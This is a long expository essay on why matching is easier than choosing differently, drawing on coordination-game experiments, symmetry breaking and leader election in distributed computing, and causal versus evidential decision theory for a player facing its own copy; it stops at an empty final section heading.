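A salient label helps players coordinate much less if they disagree even slightly about which match they prefer. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich showed this in 2008 in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*. Two players each chose X or Y and earned money only if they matched. In the basic version, any match paid each player $5. In the others, a match on X paid one player more than $5 and the other $5, and a match on Y did the reverse.

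*Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) reports the results in the middle two columns below. The last column shows how often players would match in the mixed equilibrium, where each chooses their own favourite with probability *L*/(*L* + 5).

| Larger payoff *L* | Chose X | Expected matching rate | Mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 (equal payoffs) | 76% | 64% | 50% |
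| $5.10 | 52% | 38% | 50% |
| $6 | 48% | 46% | 50% |
| $10 | 48% | 47% | 44% |

When the payoffs differed by ten cents, players coordinated less often than if they had tossed coins, because most chose the option that paid the other player more. If there were equally many players in each position, the figures for $5.10 imply that only about a quarter of the players who stood to earn more from X chose it, compared with about three-quarters of the others. At $6 and $10, most players in both positions chose the option that paid themselves more, which also led to mismatches.

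Level-k theory can account for both patterns. A player should hold out if they expect the other to give way, and otherwise give way. Crawford and colleagues favoured an explanation of this kind, in which players use labels only to break ties between equal payoffs. Because the theory is flexible enough to fit both patterns, it is harder to predict which will occur.

Small stakes don't seem to be the explanation. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) repeated the experiment with all payoffs divided by ten and again with them tripled. Larger stakes led more people to choose the salient label when payoffs were equal. When payoffs were unequal, the matching rate stayed close to the mixed-equilibrium rate whatever the stakes.

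### Changes in symmetry

Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics read the experiment differently. They argue that a small change in payoffs matters because it changes which options and players are interchangeable. They apply this to a second set of games from the same study. Each player chose one of three slices of a pie, two coloured (A and B) and one uncoloured (C), and again had to match the other player's choice. Each cell gives player 1's payoff from a match, then player 2's.

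| Match on A | Match on B | Match on C | Chose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 94% |
| 5, 6 | 6, 5 | 5, 5 | about 90% |
| 5, 10 | 10, 5 | 5, 5 | about 80% |
| 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 5, 5 | 43% |
| 6, 6 | 5, 5 | 6, 6 | 64% |

When all payoffs are equal, only C is unique. In the second and third games, swapping the players also swaps A and B, so advice for player 1 to choose A is also advice for player 2 to choose B, and they fail to match. Only C guarantees a match, and most people chose it, even though each player had a slice that could have paid more.

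The results of the fourth game count against the theory. A and B are interchangeable and each pay 6, but players who pick between them at random match only half the time and so earn 3 on average. They would do better if they both chose C, which pays 5, just as players in the colour game do better if they both choose red. Only 43% chose C, and if the rest split evenly between A and B, two players matched about 35% of the time, only slightly more often than if they had chosen slices at random.

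Alós–Ferrer and Kuzmics suggest that coloured slices may have stood out more than uncoloured ones and pulled people away from C. In the fifth game, payoffs and colours together identify every slice, but A and C are tied at 6, so the theory makes no prediction. Most people chose C. Alós–Ferrer and Kuzmics explain this by supposing that the uncoloured slice stands out more, and they admit that this doesn't fit well with their first explanation.

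They say that the X–Y games could be discussed similarly, but symmetry seems to explain less there. When payoffs are unequal, the labels X and Y leave no symmetries, so "both choose X" remains permissible advice. Many players declined to use a salient option that they could all identify.

Symmetry better predicts the answers to one of Schelling's bargaining questions. Two people each claim part of $100 and get what they claimed only if the claims total no more than $100. If claims must be in whole dollars, the only equilibrium that treats the players alike is for both to claim $50. Most of Schelling's respondents claimed $50.

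People can also use symmetries that they have to work out, but only to a limited extent. Alós–Ferrer and Kuzmics describe an experiment by Andreas Blume and Uri Gneezy (2000) that comes close to playing without shared labels. Two players saw a disc divided into identical sectors, with nothing to show which way up it was. Each picked a sector, and the experimenters marked both picks without showing who had made which. The players then picked again and won a prize if their second picks matched.

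With three sectors, two different first picks leave one untouched sector, and players often found it. With nine, the first picks might have two sectors between them on one side and five on the other. The middle one of the five is then the only sector unlike all the others, but players mostly failed to match on it. In a later experiment, Blume and Gneezy found that some people recognised the unique sector but feared that their partner wouldn't.

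### Level-k reasoning against team reasoning

Nicholas Bardsley, Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (2010) used three tasks to try to distinguish secondary salience from team reasoning. People picked any item from a list, guessed what someone else had picked, or tried to pick the same item as someone else. A level-k player should choose much the same items in the matching task as in the guessing task. A team reasoner should look for an item that is unique in some way, even if few people would pick it for its own sake.

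Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, report two of the results. Dutch subjects saw Mannheim, the only non-capital, along with Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. Only 17% guessed Mannheim, but 44% chose it when trying to match, as team reasoning predicts. English subjects saw Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome; 51% guessed Paris and 61% chose it when trying to match, which fits level-k.

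Bardsley and colleagues took this as a sign of skill, because most people in each place had found the same way of reasoning. But the Dutch and English subjects also saw different lists, and Paris may have been a more obvious choice for the English than any capital on the other list was for the Dutch.

Gneezy and Rottenstreich varied the lists systematically. They gave undergraduates in San Diego three cards, two naming American presidents and one naming a Chinese city. The students shuffled the cards so that nobody could use their order, then chose one, and won $5 if their choice matched a partner's. Another group won $5 for guessing what a partner had picked freely, and a third for matching on the item that was different from the others. The middle columns show how many people chose the city in each task.

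| Cards | Guessing | Matching | Looking for the different one | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjin, Buchanan, Pierce | 46% | 64% | 87% | 47% |
| Shanghai, Washington, Lincoln | 51% | 38% | 92% | 33% |
| Tianjin, Washington, Lincoln | 16% | 22% | 80% | 34% |
| Shanghai, Buchanan, Pierce | 76% | 74% | 94% | 58% |

The last column gives the chance that two people in the matching task chose the same card, which would be 33% if they chose at random. People easily saw that the city was the odd one out. When all three names were fairly obscure, many also used this to match. When the cards included Washington and Lincoln, most didn't, and they matched no more often than they would have by chance.

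Team reasoning predicts that people will choose the city in all four games, but this prediction fails in the two with famous presidents. Gneezy and Rottenstreich think that people in those games relied on primary and secondary salience instead. They may be right, but level-k theory doesn't predict the results very well either. Shanghai was the most common free pick on its list, at 40%, and about half the people in the guessing task expected it. A level-1 player with accurate beliefs would therefore have chosen Shanghai, but only 38% of those trying to match did. In the game with Tianjin and the obscure presidents, a larger share of people also chose the city when they needed to match than guessed it in the guessing task.

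Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, studied when people use each kind of reasoning. They used games with three equilibria, two of them interchangeable, so a team should always aim for the third. People were more likely to choose the third if its payoffs were more equal than those of the others, and less likely if both players would earn more in either of the other two. The pie games fit this pattern, with most players choosing C when it was the equal outcome, but fewer than half choosing it when A and B paid both players more.

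### When people have to differ

*How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?* (Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden, 2014) provides the most direct comparison of matching and differing. Each of 80 students at the University of East Anglia played 18 games in which both partners won if they chose the same box and 18 in which both won if they chose different boxes. Half the students started with the matching games and half with the differing games. Each game had four or eight boxes, one of which was the odd one out, such as "love" next to "hate", "detest" and "dislike". Students learned no results until the end, when one game of each kind was drawn at random and each student earned £5 for each drawn game they had won.

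The students saw different sets of boxes in the two halves, but the experimenters used every set for both tasks. The table shows how often people chose the odd box, and an estimate of how often two random players would succeed, assuming the remaining choices were spread evenly over the other boxes.

| Boxes | Task | Chose the odd box | Estimated success | Success with random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
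| 4 | Match | 79% | 64% | 25% |
| 4 | Differ | 23% | 75% | 75% |
| 8 | Match | 76% | 59% | 12.5% |
| 8 | Differ | 15% | 87% | 87.5% |

These estimates imply average earnings of £7.12, and the students actually earned £7.13.

The odd box helped people match several times as often as they would have by chance, but it did not help them differ. When they had to differ, they chose it about as often as if they had picked at random, and Hargreaves Heap and colleagues found no systematic pattern in their choices among the other boxes. Their success rate was almost exactly that of the symmetric mixed equilibrium. Differing was still easier than matching in absolute terms, because two random choices among four or eight boxes usually differ.

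Hargreaves Heap and colleagues designed the experiment to test level-k theory. The popularity of the odd box in the matching games implies that level-0 players favour it. In the differing games, level-1 players should then avoid it, level-2 players should expect this and choose it, and higher levels should continue to alternate. A further 200 people played Hide and Seek with the same boxes, where the seeker wins £10 if the choices match and the hider wins it if they don't. Hiders should avoid the odd box at levels 1 and 2 and choose it at levels 3 and 4, while seekers should choose it at levels 1 and 4 and avoid it at levels 2 and 3. The theory therefore implies that the odd box should get at least a third of choices, averaged over hiders, seekers and people trying to differ, however the levels are distributed.

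The actual averages were 22% with four boxes and 16% with eight. Allowing for as many mistakes as people made in the matching games lowers the predicted minimum only to 31% and 28%. The theory could still hold if level-0 players behaved differently in each game, but they are supposed to respond to the boxes without thinking about the game.

In *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*, Vincent Crawford disputes the criticism of an earlier level-k model of Hide and Seek and proposes a way forward. Wolff (2017) argues for a different, three-step rule of thumb that ends in a uniform random choice, and reports that it fits matching, differing and Hide and Seek games.

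Team reasoning fits the results better in games where players must choose differently. Two players with nothing to distinguish them have no better joint plan than to choose at random, and people did roughly that. But people with no idea what to do might also choose at random, so this is weak evidence that they were reasoning as a team.

### Telling the players apart

Players can do much better than the symmetric mixed equilibrium if they can see a difference between themselves. A 2013 experiment by Andrea Isoni, Anders Poulsen, Robert Sugden and Kei Tsutsui shows how large the effect can be. Two players saw a table marked with a grid, with a "base" for each of them and two discs worth money. Each player privately claimed one or both discs. If both claimed the same disc, neither got anything. Otherwise, each kept what they had claimed.

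With two discs of equal value, this is in effect an anti-matching game, because the players win the full amount only by claiming different discs. In some versions, one disc lay nearer to each player's base, so two players who both followed the rule "claim the disc nearer your base" would claim different discs. In others, the discs were equally far from both bases. Isoni and colleagues report the share of the available money that players could expect to earn, which is roughly the chance that they claimed different discs. The last column gives the symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which each player claims the more valuable disc with probability equal to its share of the total value.

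| Values of the discs | One disc nearer each base | Position gives no help | Mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84% | 47% | 50% |
| 6 and 5 | 65% | 49% | 50% |
| 8 and 3 | 51% | 46% | 40% |
| 10 and 1 | 37% | 35% | 17% |

When the discs were equally valuable, people did far better than coin-tossers if a difference in position helped them coordinate, and slightly worse otherwise. Some of the benefit of position remained when the discs were worth 6 and 5, which suggests that players don't use labels only to break ties. In the X–Y games, by contrast, a much smaller inequality was enough to ruin the label's effect. When the discs were worth 10 and 1, position hardly mattered. But people still did about twice as well as they would have in the mixed equilibrium, because they claimed the valuable disc less often than that equilibrium requires.

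When the discs have unequal values, one player must end up with less, and the players disagree about who that should be. Isoni and colleagues separated these two effects in the "pizza night game", where the same player gets more whichever way they coordinate. Players coordinated less well than with equal payoffs, but better than when they had opposing preferences, even when one received 17 and the other 4. Conflict of interest therefore harms coordination more than inequality does.

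Negotiating also changes what players pay attention to. When both players could see each other's claims and revise them for 90 seconds, they mainly tried to claim all the available money between them, and then to keep their shares as equal as possible. Position influenced only who got the larger share when these aims didn't determine it.

Other experiments used Battle of the Sexes, in which the players have to choose the same option but prefer different ones. As in Chicken, they also have to do opposite things, because one must hold out for their favourite and the other must give way. In a version that Russell Cooper and colleagues ran in 1993, a match paid one player 600 points and the other 200. Player 1's preferred outcome occurred 19% of the time, as the symmetric mixed equilibrium predicts (3/4 × 1/4).

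Cooper and colleagues then gave player 1 a distinctive position without changing what the players could reasonably hope to win. In one variant, player 1 could opt out, which gave each player 100 points, less than either would get from any match. Player 1's preferred outcome now occurred 63% of the time. In another, player 1 moved first but player 2 couldn't see the move, and the figure was 62%. When player 1 could send a nonbinding message, it was 96%. Each change worked as a *role marker*, a fact that distinguishes one player from the other, and both players apparently took it to mean that player 2 should give way.

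Isoni and colleagues judge from such games that a conflict of interest weakens labels on players less than labels on options. But labels on players help only if they differ. Hakan Holm (2000) told Swedish students whether their opponent in Battle of the Sexes was male or female. Both men and women held out for their favourite outcome more often against women, and overall this helped them coordinate. But when two women played each other, both had the same reason to hold out, so they were more likely to fail to coordinate.

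## What identical agents need in order to choose differently

Two people can usually find some difference between them, such as which disc is nearer to whom, but two computers running the same program may have none. In distributed computing, all processors normally run the same program, and a basic task is *leader election*, in which exactly one processor must announce that it is the leader and all the others must announce that they are not. With two processors, this is the anti-matching game with "leader" and "not leader" in place of heads and tails, except that the processors can exchange messages before they answer.

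### Why identical processors stay identical

In 1980 Dana Angluin proved that messages alone are not enough for identical agents to choose differently. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) presents the idea as an induction on rounds, using a ring of processors that run the same deterministic program, start in the same state and work in lockstep. In each round, every processor sends messages to its neighbours, receives theirs and computes its next state.

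All the processors start in the same state. If they are in the same state at the start of a round, they send the same messages and so receive the same messages. They then perform the same computation on the same data and end the round in the same state. They are therefore in the same state after every round, so if one ever announces that it is the leader, they all do so at the same moment.

The argument also covers networks in which only some processors are interchangeable. It shows that the processors cannot choose a leader if each has at least one counterpart that runs the same code and has corresponding neighbours. The smallest case is two copies connected by a telephone line. Bunthut made the same point in the discussion under *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories*. A player could work out what its copy would send from what it would send itself, so it would learn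 nothing new from the copy's messages.

According to *Exact Quantum Algorithms for the Leader Election Problem* (2007), Angluin's own setting was less restrictive because it let any two neighbouring processors settle a winner between them. A network of two could therefore elect a leader, but infinitely many larger networks still could not. In *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, Itai and Rodeh restate the argument with a ring of four processors, in which opposite processors always stay in the same state. If processor 1 wins against processor 2, processor 3 can win against processor 4 in the same way, leaving two winners in identical positions.

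Blanchard and Guerraoui write in *On The Smallest Grain of Salt to Get a Unique Identity* that systems of identical agents need "some grain of salt", meaning a small departure from perfect symmetry.

### Random bits and messages

The induction breaks down if the processors can toss coins, because two processors in the same state may then move to different states. Two copies that can exchange messages but not toss coins have no chance of differing. If they can toss coins but not exchange messages, the chance is at most 1/2, and it is much higher if they can do both.

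Adam Shimi described a suitable protocol in the discussion with Bunthut. Each copy draws *n* random bits, reads them as a number and sends the number to the other. The copy with the smaller number says heads and the other says tails. If the numbers are equal, each tosses a fresh coin and says what it shows. The numbers tie with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the fresh coins then fail half the time, so

P(differ) = (1 − 2⁻ⁿ) + 2⁻ⁿ × 1/2 = 1 − 2^−(*n*+1)

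With no bits, the agents have a 1/2 chance of choosing differently. One bit each raises that chance to 3/4, and ten bits each raise it to about 99.95%. Each additional bit per agent halves the chance of failure, but it never reaches zero.

After the exchange, both copies know the same two numbers, say 3 and 5, and apply the same rule. They act differently because one drew the 3 and the other drew the 5. If neither could remember which number it drew, the exchange would not help them choose differently.

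The copies could also keep drawing until their numbers differ. If each draws one bit per round, this takes two rounds on average and eventually succeeds with probability 1. But no protocol can guarantee success by a deadline, as *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* explains. Such a protocol would have to succeed even when every coin landed heads, so replacing each toss with "heads" would give a deterministic protocol that elects a leader, which Angluin's theorem rules out.

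Itai and Rodeh extend the method to a ring whose size the processors know. In each phase, if *a* processors remain, each becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a*. Each candidate sends a token round the ring so that every processor can count the candidates. A sole candidate becomes the leader. If there are several, only they continue to the next phase. If there are none, all *a* processors try again. Two processors need two phases on average. In larger rings the average approaches about 2.44, so a ring of a thousand needs hardly more phases than a ring of two, although each phase takes longer because the tokens have further to travel.

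The ten robots that needed exactly one robot to choose *b* in effect ran only one phase of this method, which is why they succeeded just 39% of the time. If they could count the *b*s and try again, they would be sure to succeed eventually.

Processors that don't know the size of the ring can end up with two leaders. In a ring of 2*n* processors, the two halves may happen to draw the same random numbers for some time. Two processors on opposite sides may then each conclude that they have won the election in a ring of *n*, and both declare themselves leader.

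The messages also have to convey the random draws. *Beyond 2-Edge-Connectivity* (2025) studies networks whose nodes can send each other only pulses without content. If such a network has a property called edge symmetry, no terminating randomised protocol can elect a leader with probability above 1/2. Two copies that cannot communicate can also choose differently with probability 1/2.

Finally, the agents' random numbers have to be independent. Fraigniaud, Gelles and Lotker (2021) point out in *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* that computers usually get their random numbers from deterministic generators, which can produce the same output on different machines. They cite a finding that more than 250,000 supposedly independent devices had generated the same keys for SSH, a system for logging in to remote computers.

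Fraigniaud and colleagues ask when processors can elect a leader if several of them may share a random source. If all messages go on a common blackboard, they can do so if and only if some source feeds exactly one processor. If each pair of processors has a private channel instead, a weaker condition guarantees that election is possible, namely that the numbers of processors on the different sources have no common divisor greater than 1.

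Suppose two processors share one source of randomness and three others share a second source. If all five communicate through a blackboard, every processor behaves the same way as at least one other, so none can become the leader. If they have private channels, each of the two can pair off with one of the three, and the processor left unpaired can lead. Two copies that share a single source can't choose a leader under either arrangement.

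### Names, networks and timing

Role markers make the problem easy. If one copy sees "you are player 1" and the other sees "you are player 2", both can follow the policy "player 1 says heads, player 2 says tails". Their choices then always differ, without any messages or coin flips. The copies still share one policy, but they act differently because they have observed different things.

Having different names does not guarantee that identical agents will choose differently. Suppose two copies have different serial numbers from 0 to 9, and each sees only its own. They could agree in advance that an even number means heads and an odd number means tails. Whichever number one copy has, five of the nine numbers left for the other give the opposite choice, so if all pairs are equally likely, they choose differently 5/9 of the time. No other rule does better without messages. If they can tell each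 other their numbers, they can always choose differently by having the copy with the smaller number choose heads and the other choose tails.

In *Bit Complexity of Breaking and Achieving Symmetry in Chains and Rings*, Dinitz, Moran and Rajsbaum (2007) worked out how much two processors must communicate to use such names. If there are *M* possible names, electing a leader takes at least 2⌊log₂ *M*⌋ − 3 bits in the worst case, and 2⌈log₂ *M*⌉ − 2 bits are always enough, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 1,024 possible names, the worst case is therefore 17 or 18 bits. If both processors know both names beforehand, they need no communication, because the program can specify which of them leads. "You are player 1" works without messages for the same reason, since a player told this knows how the other one differs.

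A processor's position in a network can also serve as a role marker. If three processors are connected in a line, the middle one has two neighbours and the others have one each, so the program can assign the role of leader to the processor with two neighbours.

A network may be unable to elect a leader even when one processor occupies a unique position. *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks*, by Boldi, Shammah and colleagues, gives an example in which every symmetry of the network leaves one point in place, yet no deterministic algorithm can elect a leader. The processors have no map and learn about the network only through their neighbours, so processors in different positions can receive exactly the same information for ever. An asymmetry therefore helps agents only if it makes them observe different things.

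Differences in timing can also let identical agents choose differently. Boldi and colleagues note that two linked processors cannot elect a leader in lockstep, but can if they become active one at a time. The first to act can detect that the other has done nothing yet and claim the lead. In one sense perfect lockstep is the stranger assumption, since two processors with random speeds have zero probability of acting at exactly the same time. In Bunthut's puzzle, the copies' surroundings are identical too, which rules out such accidents.

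Miller, Pelc and Yadav (2020), in *Deterministic Leader Election in Anonymous Radio Networks*, study identical deterministic radio nodes distinguished only by when they wake up. Different wake-up times are necessary for electing a leader, but not always sufficient. For each combination of network and wake-up times that permits an election, Miller and colleagues construct an algorithm to elect a leader.

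### Public and private signals

Copies that can't exchange messages may still get a signal from outside. A public signal, which both copies see, doesn't help them choose differently. If a screen shows both copies the same random word, their shared policy gives each the same probability of saying heads, so whatever the word is, they differ at most half the time, even if they flip independent coins.

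A public announcement cannot by itself make identical copies choose differently, whatever its wording. If they are told "One of you say heads and the other tails," neither copy knows which one it is. "Player 1 say heads" works only if the copies already have role markers. A public signal can, however, help strangers agree by making one option stand out to both of them.

A traffic light gets drivers to act differently by showing red to one and green to the other. A participant in the discussion of Bunthut's post used this example to explain *correlated equilibrium*, a concept Robert Aumann introduced. A device draws a combination of actions from a probability distribution that all the players know, and shows each player only their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying, given what their own instruction reveals about the others'.

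For two players, let *P*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that the device tells player 1 to do *a* and player 2 to do *b*. Player 1 has no reason to disobey if, for every instruction *a* and every alternative *a*′,

Σ_b *P*(*a*, *b*) × [*u*₁(*a*, *b*) − *u*₁(*a*′, *b*)] ≥ 0

Here *u*₁ is player 1's payoff, and the sum runs over player 2's possible instructions. A matching condition applies to player 2. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the device draws the two instructions independently.

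In the anti-matching game, the device could choose heads–tails or tails–heads with probability 1/2 each. A player told "heads" can then infer that the other was told "tails", so obeying yields 1 and disobeying yields 0. The sum is 1/2 × (1 − 0) = 1/2 for either instruction, so both players obey and always win.

Copies can use a random signal that assigns each of them a role, since both can follow the same policy of acting on the signal. The roles are drawn afresh each time, so neither copy has a permanent one. In Chicken, the signal lets each driver go straight half the time while the other swerves. This is fair to both drivers and avoids the crashes that happen when each randomises independently.

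Agents can use the history of play as their signal instead of a purpose-built device. The participant who mentioned traffic lights added that agents do this in results on how they learn correlated equilibria. In a repeated anti-matching game, past choices can supply roles once the players have chosen differently for the first time. But deterministic copies who start with the same information always make the same choices, so their history can't create that first difference.

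### What each resource achieves

The table shows two copies' best chance of winning each penny game. The players have shared labels in every row except the first.

| Resource | Matching game | Anti-matching game |
|---|---|---|
| No shared labels, independent coins | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shared labels, deterministic copies | 1 | 0 |
| Shared labels, independent coins | 1 | 1/2 |
| Role markers | 1 | 1 |
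| Public signal, independent coins | 1 | 1/2 |
| Private correlated signals | 1 | 1 |
| Messages with *n* random bits each | 1 | 1 − 2^−(*n*+1) |

In the matching game, copies need only shared labels, so the later rows add nothing there. In the anti-matching game, they need both shared labels and a way to tell the players apart. If the copies in the two rooms with unmarked buttons had to light different lamps to win, role markers would let player 1 press left and player 2 press right. But neither would know whether those buttons were wired to different lamps, so they would still win only half the time if both wirings were equally likely.

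### Two families of tasks

Researchers in distributed computing treat agreement and symmetry-breaking as separate families of tasks, and Shimi had this distinction in mind when objecting to Bunthut's puzzle. *Tight Conditions for Binary-Output Tasks under Crashes* (Albouy, Fernández Anta and colleagues, 2025) informally describes an agreement task as one that sets a maximum number of different outputs, and a symmetry-breaking task as one that sets a minimum.

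The main agreement task is *consensus*, in which each process (a running program) proposes a value and all must settle on one of the proposals. Symmetry-breaking tasks include leader election and *renaming*. *Wait-Freedom with Advice* (Delporte-Gallet, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2011) describes renaming as a task in which processes from a large pool of potential participants each choose a different new name from a short list.

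A third symmetry-breaking task, *weak symmetry breaking*, is even closer to the anti-matching game. Each process chooses 0 or 1, and they must not all choose the same value. *An Equivariance Theorem with Applications to Renaming* (2011) requires solutions to be anonymous, because otherwise the program could simply assign 0 to one named process and 1 to another. For *n* processes, the task is equivalent to renaming with 2*n* − 2 new names, according to *Structure theory of flip graphs with applications to Weak Symmetry Breaking* (2015). With two processes there are two new names, so both tasks require the processes to choose differently.

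If nothing fails, a leader makes agreement easy, because the leader can pick a value and send it to everyone else. More generally, Fraigniaud and colleagues prove that if the processors in an anonymous network can elect a leader, they can also solve every task that gives the same output to processors with the same input. They send their inputs to the leader, which works out the answer for all of them.

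Being able to agree does not mean that identical agents can choose differently. Without randomness, identical processors in a symmetric network can reach consensus as long as nothing fails, but by Angluin's theorem they can't elect a leader. After two copies agree on heads, they are still in the same state as each other.

Dinitz and colleagues show that agreement does little to help processors elect a leader, even when the processors have different names. In their version of consensus, all processors must output 0 if every name is an even number and 1 if every name is odd. Adding a 0 to the end of each name in binary makes every name even, so all the processors know at once that the answer is 0. But the names still differ as they did before, and electing a leader is just as hard. Being given the consensus value therefore can't reduce the resources needed for election by more than a constant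 factor.

Electing a leader can take more communication than reaching consensus, depending on how communication is measured. Two processors can reach consensus with 2 bits however many possible names there are, but the number of bits they need to elect a leader grows with the logarithm of the number of possible names. In a ring of *n* processors, both tasks take a number of messages proportional to *n* log *n*.

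### When agreement is the harder task

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves a limit on agreement in *asynchronous* systems, where messages always arrive but may take any length of time. If even one process might crash, no deterministic consensus protocol can guarantee that the others ever reach a decision, because there is no way to tell a crashed process from a very slow one.

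The proof relies on situations in which both 0 and 1 are still possible outcomes. If there were none at the start, the initial proposals would always settle the result. Changing the proposals one process at a time would lead from a start that yields 0 to one that yields 1, so at some step changing a single process's proposal would change the result. But if that process crashed before doing anything, the others couldn't tell the two starts apart and would have to decide the same way in both, which contradicts the assumption that the proposals settle the result.

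At least one starting situation is therefore undecided. Fischer and colleagues then show that from any undecided situation, some order of message deliveries leads to another undecided one. Repeating this forever delivers every message and lets every process keep working, but the processes never reach a decision.

The theorem by Fischer and colleagues doesn't prevent copies from winning the matching game by always saying heads. It concerns agreement on a value that isn't fixed in advance, and it excludes that solution by requiring that both 0 and 1 be possible decisions. It also allows protocols that reach a decision with probability 1 but by no fixed deadline, which is the kind of guarantee that coin flips provide in leader election.

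Albouy and colleagues compare the two families when processes can crash but have distinct identities. In an asynchronous system, consensus on 0 or 1 is possible only if no process can crash. They also define *disagreement*, a task in which both 0 and 1 must appear among the outputs. When up to *t* of the *n* processes may crash, disagreement is possible whenever *n* is greater than 3*t*/2 + 1.

Three processes are enough to guarantee that both 0 and 1 are output even if one process crashes. The first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. The third waits until it learns of either output, then gives the opposite one. If the third crashes, the first two still differ. If one of the first two crashes before giving its output, the third supplies the missing value. The same three processes could not guarantee consensus. Differing is therefore easier than agreeing when processes have identities that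 assign their roles and one may crash, whereas agreeing is easier for identical copies.

Agreement and symmetry-breaking are equally hard in at least one setting. Delporte-Gallet and colleagues study asynchronous processes that receive hints about which parts of the system have failed. They prove that giving *j* processes distinct names from a list of exactly *j* requires the same information about failures as consensus. Longer lists make the task easier because each spare name allows one more process to work on it at the same time.

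## Causal and evidential decision theory

Processors in a network follow a protocol that someone wrote for all of them, but the player in Bunthut's puzzle has to decide alone what to say, knowing that the other player is a copy. Saying heads doesn't cause the copy to say heads, but it is strong evidence that the copy will. Philosophers disagree about whether such evidence should count in the decision.

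### Two formulas

The disagreement began with *Newcomb's problem*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You may take an opaque box, or that box and a second one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if they expected you to take it alone, and left it empty otherwise. Your choice can't change the contents, so taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more. Yet people who take only the opaque box usually get $1 million, while people who take both usually get only $1,000. *Dependency Equilibria*, by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, cites a 2020 survey of 1,071 philosophers in which 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one.

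Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, compares the formulas behind the two answers. Let *K*₁, *K*₂ and so on be the possible states of the world, which the agent can't influence, and let *v*(*A*, *K*ⱼ) be the value of doing *A* in state *K*ⱼ. *Causal decision theory* weights these values by how probable each state is:

*U*(*A*) = Σⱼ pr(*K*ⱼ) × *v*(*A*, *K*ⱼ)

*Evidential decision theory* weights them by how probable each state is given that the agent does *A*:

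*V*(*A*) = Σⱼ pr(*K*ⱼ | *A*) × *v*(*A*, *K*ⱼ)

Under both theories, the agent should choose an act with the highest value. Their formulas for value give the same result if an act provides no evidence about the state, but can give different results in problems involving copies of the agent or predictors of its choice. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Foundations of rational agency* treats the theories as one formula with two notions of how outcomes depend on acts, and adds that theories which decide for all copies at once use a third notion.

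Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, stated causal decision theory differently. As Dorst explains in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, their formula uses the probability that a state would come about if the agent did *A*. This makes no difference in the penny games, because the player's word has no effect on the copy's.

The causal formula requires states that the player can't influence. The states "the copy says the same word as I do" and "the copy says a different word" don't meet this requirement, because whether the words are the same depends partly on what the player says. A player who used these states and was certain of the first would value both words at 1 in the matching game and at 0 in the anti-matching game, even with the causal formula.

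In *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, Arntzenius (2008) shows how dividing the possibilities into the wrong states can mislead a bettor. Harry is 90% sure that the Yankees will beat the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. If the states are "the Yankees win" and "the Red Sox win", betting on the Yankees gains 70 cents on average and betting on the Red Sox loses 70 cents. If the states are "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet", the Red Sox bet looks better in both.

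### A causal player and a copy

Let *q* be the player's credence, or degree of belief, that the copy will say heads. The causal values are then:

| | Say heads | Say tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matching game | *q* | 1 − *q* |
| Anti-matching game | 1 − *q* | *q* |

If *q* is above 1/2, the player should say heads in the matching game and tails in the anti-matching game. But leaning towards a word is evidence that the copy is leaning the same way, so the player has to revise *q* and recalculate.

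Skyrms developed a theory of how such deliberation unfolds. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, describes a family of rules from this theory. Under these rules, agents become more confident that they will do an act exactly when it is better than the *status quo*, which is the average value of all the acts, weighted by the agent's credence in doing each. One such rule multiplies the credence in each act by the act's value and divides by the status quo. The copy will do whatever the player does, so the player's credence in saying heads is also *q*. In the matching game, the rule gives

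new *q* = *q*² / (*q*² + (1 − *q*)²)

A player who starts at 0.6 moves to 0.69, 0.84 and 0.96, and approaches certainty of heads. A player who starts at 0.4 approaches certainty of tails. In the anti-matching game, heads is worth 1 − *q*, so the rule gives

new *q* = *q*(1 − *q*) / 2*q*(1 − *q*) = 1/2

This player reaches 1/2 in one step from any starting point except 0 and 1. Players who follow other rules approach 1/2 gradually or move back and forth around it first.

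A player whose credence that they will say heads is exactly 1/2 has no reason to change it in either game. In the matching game, any slight lean towards one word grows until the player is practically certain of saying it, while in the anti-matching game the lean dies away. Hare and Hedden's *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (2015) studies theories on which what you ought to do can depend on what you believe you will do. In the title's terms, decisions in the matching game are self-reinforcing, because heads looks better the surer you are of saying it, and decisions in the anti-matching game are self-frustrating, because heads looks worse.

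Causal decision theory doesn't fix the starting value of *q*. This does no harm in the matching game, because two copies start from the same value and end at the same word. In the footballers' Hi-Lo game, knowing that the other player is a copy still guarantees that they coordinate, but some starting values lead them to the worse side. If the player starts with a credence of 0.4 that the copy will go right, going right is worth 4.4 and going left is worth 6. Deliberation then leads both copies to go left, where each gets 10 instead of 11.

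In the anti-matching game, each word has a causal value of 1/2, even though the player is certain to win nothing, because copies that don't randomise always say the same word. Suppose the player could also pay 0.4 for a ticket that pays 1 if the words differ. The ticket is worth 1/2 by the causal formula, so the player would buy it while certain that it will lose.

### An evidential player and a copy

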